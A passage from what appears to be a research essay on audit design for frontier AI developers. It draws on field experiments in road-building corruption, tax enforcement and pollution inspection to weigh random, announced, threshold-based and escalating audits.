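Most obviously, these participants had much less money at stake than an AI company would. Participants in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment earned a median of $12.75, and 1,500 experimental dollars were worth one real dollar, so the largest fine was 20 cents. In the target group with a cost of 200, a single wrong choice cost about 2 cents when the chance of release was 10% and about 4 cents when it was 90%. People with so little at stake may not bother to work out the best choice. A company deciding whether to skip a test before a model launch worth millions would probably be more careful, so it may respond more sharply to an audit rate than the students did, and more as the theory predicts.

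But a company also has many decision-makers, whereas Cason and Gangadharan's participants each decided alone. A developer's lawyers may know the audit rate while the team that runs the tests knows only its release date. An announcement that reaches only the lawyers may do little to change what the testing team does. Experiments on groups whose members have unequal access to the relevant information would be more informative about this than further experiments on individuals.

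Two observations suggest that a reluctance to cheat was not the main reason for the students' unexpected compliance, though it may also have contributed. Every participant in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment violated at least a third of the time, so none was simply honest. Their instructions also used the words "comply" and "violate", while Clark and colleagues used the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B", and the two experiments had similar results under similar conditions. In the target group, the compliance rate was 63% with the loaded words and 75% with the neutral ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the word "violate" discouraged cheating.

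Alm and his colleagues fitted 30 tax years into 90 minutes, and participants saw the result of each choice almost at once. AI developers will get far less practice with an audit rule before their models or the rule changes. Rauhut and Junker gave participants new partners in each round, which made it hard to build a reputation. A frontier AI regulator will deal with the same few companies year after year, so it could learn their habits and they could find out whether it keeps its promises.

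The results about information probably apply to real industries better than the exact compliance rates do. A regulator that announces a higher audit rate will often hire more staff and get more press attention at the same time, so an outsider cannot easily tell which of these changed companies' behaviour. An experimenter can change only the announcement. Companies with more at stake than the participants in an experiment would still need to learn the audit rate from somewhere, and when audits are rare, rumours may be a large part of their evidence.

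Experimenters could use the same control to test masking. In Rauhut and Junker's and Cason and Gangadharan's experiments, an inspection always revealed a violation, and participants could not make an inspection less likely while they cheated. An experimenter could let participants pay to mask a trigger and tell only half of them what it measures. The theory predicts that participants who know what the trigger measures will violate and the rest will comply, if the experiment uses the masking cost, firing rates and audit rule from the AI example.

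## Field evidence from regulated firms and public projects

Companies and public officials have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, but researchers who study them cannot see every violation. Counting the violations inspectors find does not solve this problem, because extra inspections uncover more violations even when they deter some. The best field studies therefore measure conduct separately from inspections, for example by digging holes in a finished road or measuring air pollution from a satellite. None of the studies covers AI developers, but each tests a prediction of the inspection models.

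### Telling people that an audit will come

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with a government grant. Projects cost about $8,900 on average, and each normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the national audit agency. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The other 325 kept the 4% chance.

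After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Honest builders also lose some material, so his team built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

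In villages with the usual audit chance, 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. The next table shows how much the estimated effect depends on which spending Olken counted and whether he compared all villages or only those in the same district with similar experience of the grant programme.

| Spending | Villages compared | Change in missing share (percentage points) | Standard error |
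|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | All | −8.5 | 4.4 |
| Road only | Within similar groups | −4.8 | 3.1 |
| Road and related works, such as culverts | All | −9.1 | 4.3 |
| Road and related works, such as culverts | Within similar groups | −9.0 | 3.4 |

Olken estimates the reduction at about eight points. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from roughly zero to 17 points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The second estimate is smaller because it effectively drops the 13 of the 50 groups in which all or none of the usable villages expected an audit.

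The engineers measured the roads before the final audits. Some villages had already been audited during construction, but they did not differ significantly from villages that had only received the announcement. The reduction in theft therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from any corrections that the auditors demanded.

Almost a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain, probably because detection and punishment were too weak to deter all theft. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, the estimated share missing when an audit was certain was only about 6%. Olken did not assign election dates at random, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

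Officials also gave more jobs to their relatives. The announcement raised the chance that a relative of the project head worked on the road by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 6, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Officials seem to have switched to a violation that the auditors did not check. Relatives might instead be more reliable workers, but Olken found no similar increase among people with many other social ties in the village, which makes that explanation somewhat less likely.

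An experiment with audit rates of only 4% and 100% cannot locate a deterrence threshold between them. Olken suggests that a rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit. An audit cost $335 and cut missing spending by about $468 per village. At a 25% rate, audits would cost about $84 per village, so they would pay for themselves even if they cut missing spending by only a fifth as much.

A larger experiment in Denmark, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), separated the effect of an audit from the effect of a warning. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of over 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

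Past audits and threatening letters both raised self-reported income. Neither affected income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, where there was already little evasion. The effect of past audits contrasts with the bomb-crater effect, in which participants in laboratory tax experiments complied less just after an audit. Danish taxpayers may have taken an audit as a sign that the tax authority was watching them, though the experiment does not show what they believed.

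For AI, the difference between the two kinds of income suggests that announcing audits matters most for claims that only the developer can verify. If a cloud provider reports how much computing power a developer used, the regulator has less need to threaten an audit of that figure than of the developer's account of its internal safety tests.

### Random or suspicion-led inspection

An inspector that can tell which firms are likely to violate should do better by targeting the firms it suspects than by inspecting at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants increased their compliance only slightly.

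Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the plants assigned extra inspections and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the legal limit. Extreme polluters bore most of the costs of regulation, so a plant only moderately over the limit had little to fear from another visit.

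In the same version, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection cost a plant in the experimental group about half as much as one in the comparison group. Doubling the number of inspections therefore raised the expected cost of polluting by at most half. A regulator that reported only its inspections and citations would have greatly overestimated the programme's success.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected some far more often than others. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection per year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these discretionary inspections reduce pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

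That threefold advantage comes from a simulation. The estimate uses some numbers from the experiment, but it also depends on a model in which the regulator sees an imperfect sign of each plant's pollution and chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. The experiment showed more directly that doubling inspections at random had little effect. This does not show that random inspections never deter, since the inspection rate may still have been too low, or the penalties too small, for most plants to respond.

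The regulator's information was also poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. So when a few plants produce much of the pollution, inspections guided by even weak warning signs can cut the total more than random inspections. The case for following suspicions is weaker if a developer with a good record could commit the violation that matters most. In Gujarat, a firm with a good record might go more than a year without an inspection.

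The random inspections were still useful for measurement, because they helped the researchers judge whether the regulator was choosing the right plants.

### Known schedules and suppressed warnings

In the United States, many air pollution monitors record fine particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. The inspection models predict more pollution on the other five days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) tested this with daily satellite observations from 2001 to 2013, which include the days when the monitors are off.

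The satellite readings showed 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around sites that monitored every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that ran every sixth day was retired. Weather and the weekly traffic cycle are therefore unlikely explanations. The satellite passes only once a day and averages pollution over an area ten kilometres wide, so it can detect what a single factory does only roughly.

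The average gap was small, but it was much larger where the stakes were high. It exceeded 7% in counties where recent pollution had come close to the legal limit and was almost zero in counties where the air had recently been clean. Counties that break the limit face tighter controls on local industry and can lose federal highway money, so those near it had the strongest reason to look clean on monitored days.

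A gap of 7% can change a county's legal status. Suppose particle levels are 16 micrograms per cubic metre on unmonitored days and 7% lower on every monitored day. The monitor then records an average of 14.9, which meets the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study, while the true average is 15.8. (This assumes that the satellite's percentage gap carries over to measurements on the ground, which may not hold exactly.)

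Local governments appear to have helped. On monitored days, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to cut pollution. An audit schedule can similarly influence an AI developer's conduct even when nobody sets out to deceive the inspector. Managers might ask for extra care in the weeks before a known audit.

Monitoring every day would cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of random dates. Random dates would have made it harder to cut pollution only when the monitor was running, but Zou's study does not show how much pollution they would have prevented.

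The people who run a monitor can also switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether shutdowns coincided with local governments' warnings of bad air. They tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Testing each monitor separately at the usual 5% level would produce about 65 false positives, so they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests.

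The timing of missing data can therefore be a useful audit trigger on its own. An AI regulator might not be able to recover test logs that a developer failed to keep, but it could check whether the gaps tended to fall just before risky releases.

Olken's experiment also included a different kind of warning sign, comments from residents. In about a third of the villages, residents received invitations to public meetings about the project, along with anonymous forms for commenting on it. Project staff read out a summary of the comments at each meeting. Schools distributed the forms in some villages, and neighbourhood heads, who had ties to the village government, distributed them in others.

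When schools distributed the forms, the share of road spending that was missing fell by an estimated 7.0 percentage points (standard error 4.1). When neighbourhood heads distributed them, it rose by an estimated 2.5 points (standard error 3.6). Comments that came through the neighbourhood heads were also more favourable, probably because the heads gave the forms to their supporters. The forms did not trigger audits and the estimates are imprecise, but the results suggest that a whistleblower line run by the developer would be a poor trigger for audits.

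### Known thresholds

A firm that knows the threshold for closer scrutiny can try to stay just below it. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. According to an earlier version of the research, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, the unit has additional resources to verify the transactions these firms report.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, looked for an unusual number of firms just below €6 million, a pattern called bunching. They used the accounts that Spanish firms must submit to a public registry. To see how the method works, suppose that nearby revenue bands each contain about 200 firms, but the band just below the threshold contains 260 and the one just above contains 140. A researcher would infer that about 60 firms had moved below the line. (These numbers are invented.)

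Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found bunching below the threshold, and it was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. This supports the idea that firms were avoiding the tax unit. Extra inspectors can compare one company's invoices with another's, but they can do less with a business that sells to the public for cash, so that business has less reason to stay below the threshold.

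The comparison was not a randomised experiment. Bunching can also arise if another legal duty begins at the same amount, and bunching alone does not show whether firms sold less or only reported less. Tax monitoring is a more convincing explanation because firms with better records responded more strongly, but the study did not test a secret or randomly drawn threshold.

The Illinois audit duty for AI developers has a similar threshold, at $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer close to that figure might delay a sale or record income in another company. The largest developers have too much revenue to avoid the duty this way, but any developer could respond to thresholds inside the audit rule, such as a test score that triggers a deep audit. The paper-trail result suggests that adding auditors will achieve little unless the law requires developers to keep records that auditors can cross-check.

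### Escalation by past record

Harrington's model predicts that an inspector with limited penalties can get more compliance by treating repeat offenders more severely. The EPA does this with factories that pollute the air. Repeat offenders can receive high fines and become "high priority violators". *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how much this system achieves. According to Figueiredo's summary of the paper, the sample was 107,705 factories.

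Blundell and colleagues estimate that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines. Keeping damage at its current level would instead require fines 519% higher.

Neither scenario took place, so both figures come from their model of factories and the regulator. In the model, a factory decides when to invest in equipment that reduces pollution by comparing the cost with the fines and priority status it expects if it waits. The researchers use factories' decisions to infer how costly each of these outcomes is, allowing the costs to vary between factories. They then remove escalation from the model and calculate what factories would do.

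The data therefore support the finding that most factories want to avoid fines and priority status, provided the model describes their decisions well. The estimated gains from escalation also depend on factories responding as the model predicts to a system they had never faced. If some factories invested because their equipment was old or their neighbours complained, the model could overstate the effect of escalation.

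The estimates also combine the effects of heavier fines and priority status, so they do not show what would happen if a bad record only raised the chance of an audit. Like Harrington's rule, the result is more relevant to repeated reporting failures by AI developers than to a single catastrophic violation.

### Surprise inspections of nuclear facilities

The closest match to random deep audits is in arms control, but there is no comparable estimate of deterrence there. The standard agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and states without nuclear weapons normally requires notice of routine inspections, but it also lets the agency carry out some of them unannounced, using random sampling. In a short-notice random inspection, the operator can't predict the date and has little time to prepare.

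At a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, the operator can record deliveries and shipments in a secure "mailbox" and keep the items on site for an agreed period. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the items with the entries. Because the operator had to make the entries before it knew about the visit, it cannot adjust them to suit the inspectors. An AI regulator could similarly have developers deposit their test results before it randomly selects which developers to audit.

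To estimate deterrence, researchers would need to know how often states would divert nuclear material under different inspection rates. The agency does not assign plants at random to go without inspection, and there is no equivalent of Olken's engineers to measure diversion independently. If inspectors find nothing missing, they may have deterred a diversion, failed to notice one, or visited a state that never intended one. Comparing states does not help much, since those inspected more closely may also differ in their nuclear activities and politics.

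The known failures are also hard to use as evidence about random inspection. Before 1991, Iraq carried out much of its secret nuclear weapons work at undeclared sites, which random visits to declared plants could not have reached. The case is more useful for showing the danger of leaving sites unmonitored than for deciding how often to inspect declared ones.

### How frontier AI differs

The most obvious obstacle to a similar study of AI audits is the small number of developers. Olken had 608 villages and still could not estimate the effect of audits very precisely. A regulator testing whether a new audit rule had cut the violation rate from 2% to 1% would need about 2,300 observations in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. With 16 developers split equally between the groups, this would take about 290 rounds, even if audits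 found every violation and each developer's rounds counted as separate observations.

Developers would also influence one another. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because he expected officials in neighbouring villages to worry that the auditors would visit them too. Frontier developers compete for the same staff and follow the same regulators, so an announcement to eight of them would soon reach the other eight. Comparing the two groups could then understate the announcement's effect.

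Averages are also less useful when violations are rare and severe. The Indonesian and US studies measured missing money or pollution, which vary a little from one village or day to the next. A regulator concerned about a model that could help someone build a weapon may see no violations for years and then one that causes enormous harm. A drop in the average number of minor violations would be weak evidence that severe ones had become less likely.

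Developers also have little experience from which to judge the penalties. The law may set a maximum fine, but a company also needs to know how often regulators will impose it, whether courts will uphold it, and how customers will react. Blundell and colleagues could infer the cost of fines from the choices of many factories under an established system. Similar estimates for AI would rest mostly on assumptions, and Olken's results for officials facing re-election suggest the assumed penalty could matter a great deal.

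A new AI regulator has no past audits to show how different developers respond. The Gujarat regulator had experience with the plants it inspected, and its information was still poor. An AI regulator will probably start with worse information, so audits it targets on suspicion may not come close to the threefold advantage over random inspections that Duflo and colleagues estimated.

The evidence on known schedules and uninspected conduct probably applies more readily to AI. It requires only that people know what the inspector will look at and can change what they do, so it does not depend on having many firms. A software company can often change its conduct faster than a factory can, so the response could be larger than the gaps Zou measured. But a company with a reputation to protect might take fewer risks than a county government trying to avoid a pollution penalty.

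An AI regulator could collect some evidence of its own from frequent, minor duties such as incident reporting. It could announce audits for a random selection of reports and check the reports' completeness against users' accounts of the incidents that the developer had not seen. But a developer that files careful paperwork might still conceal a dangerous test result.
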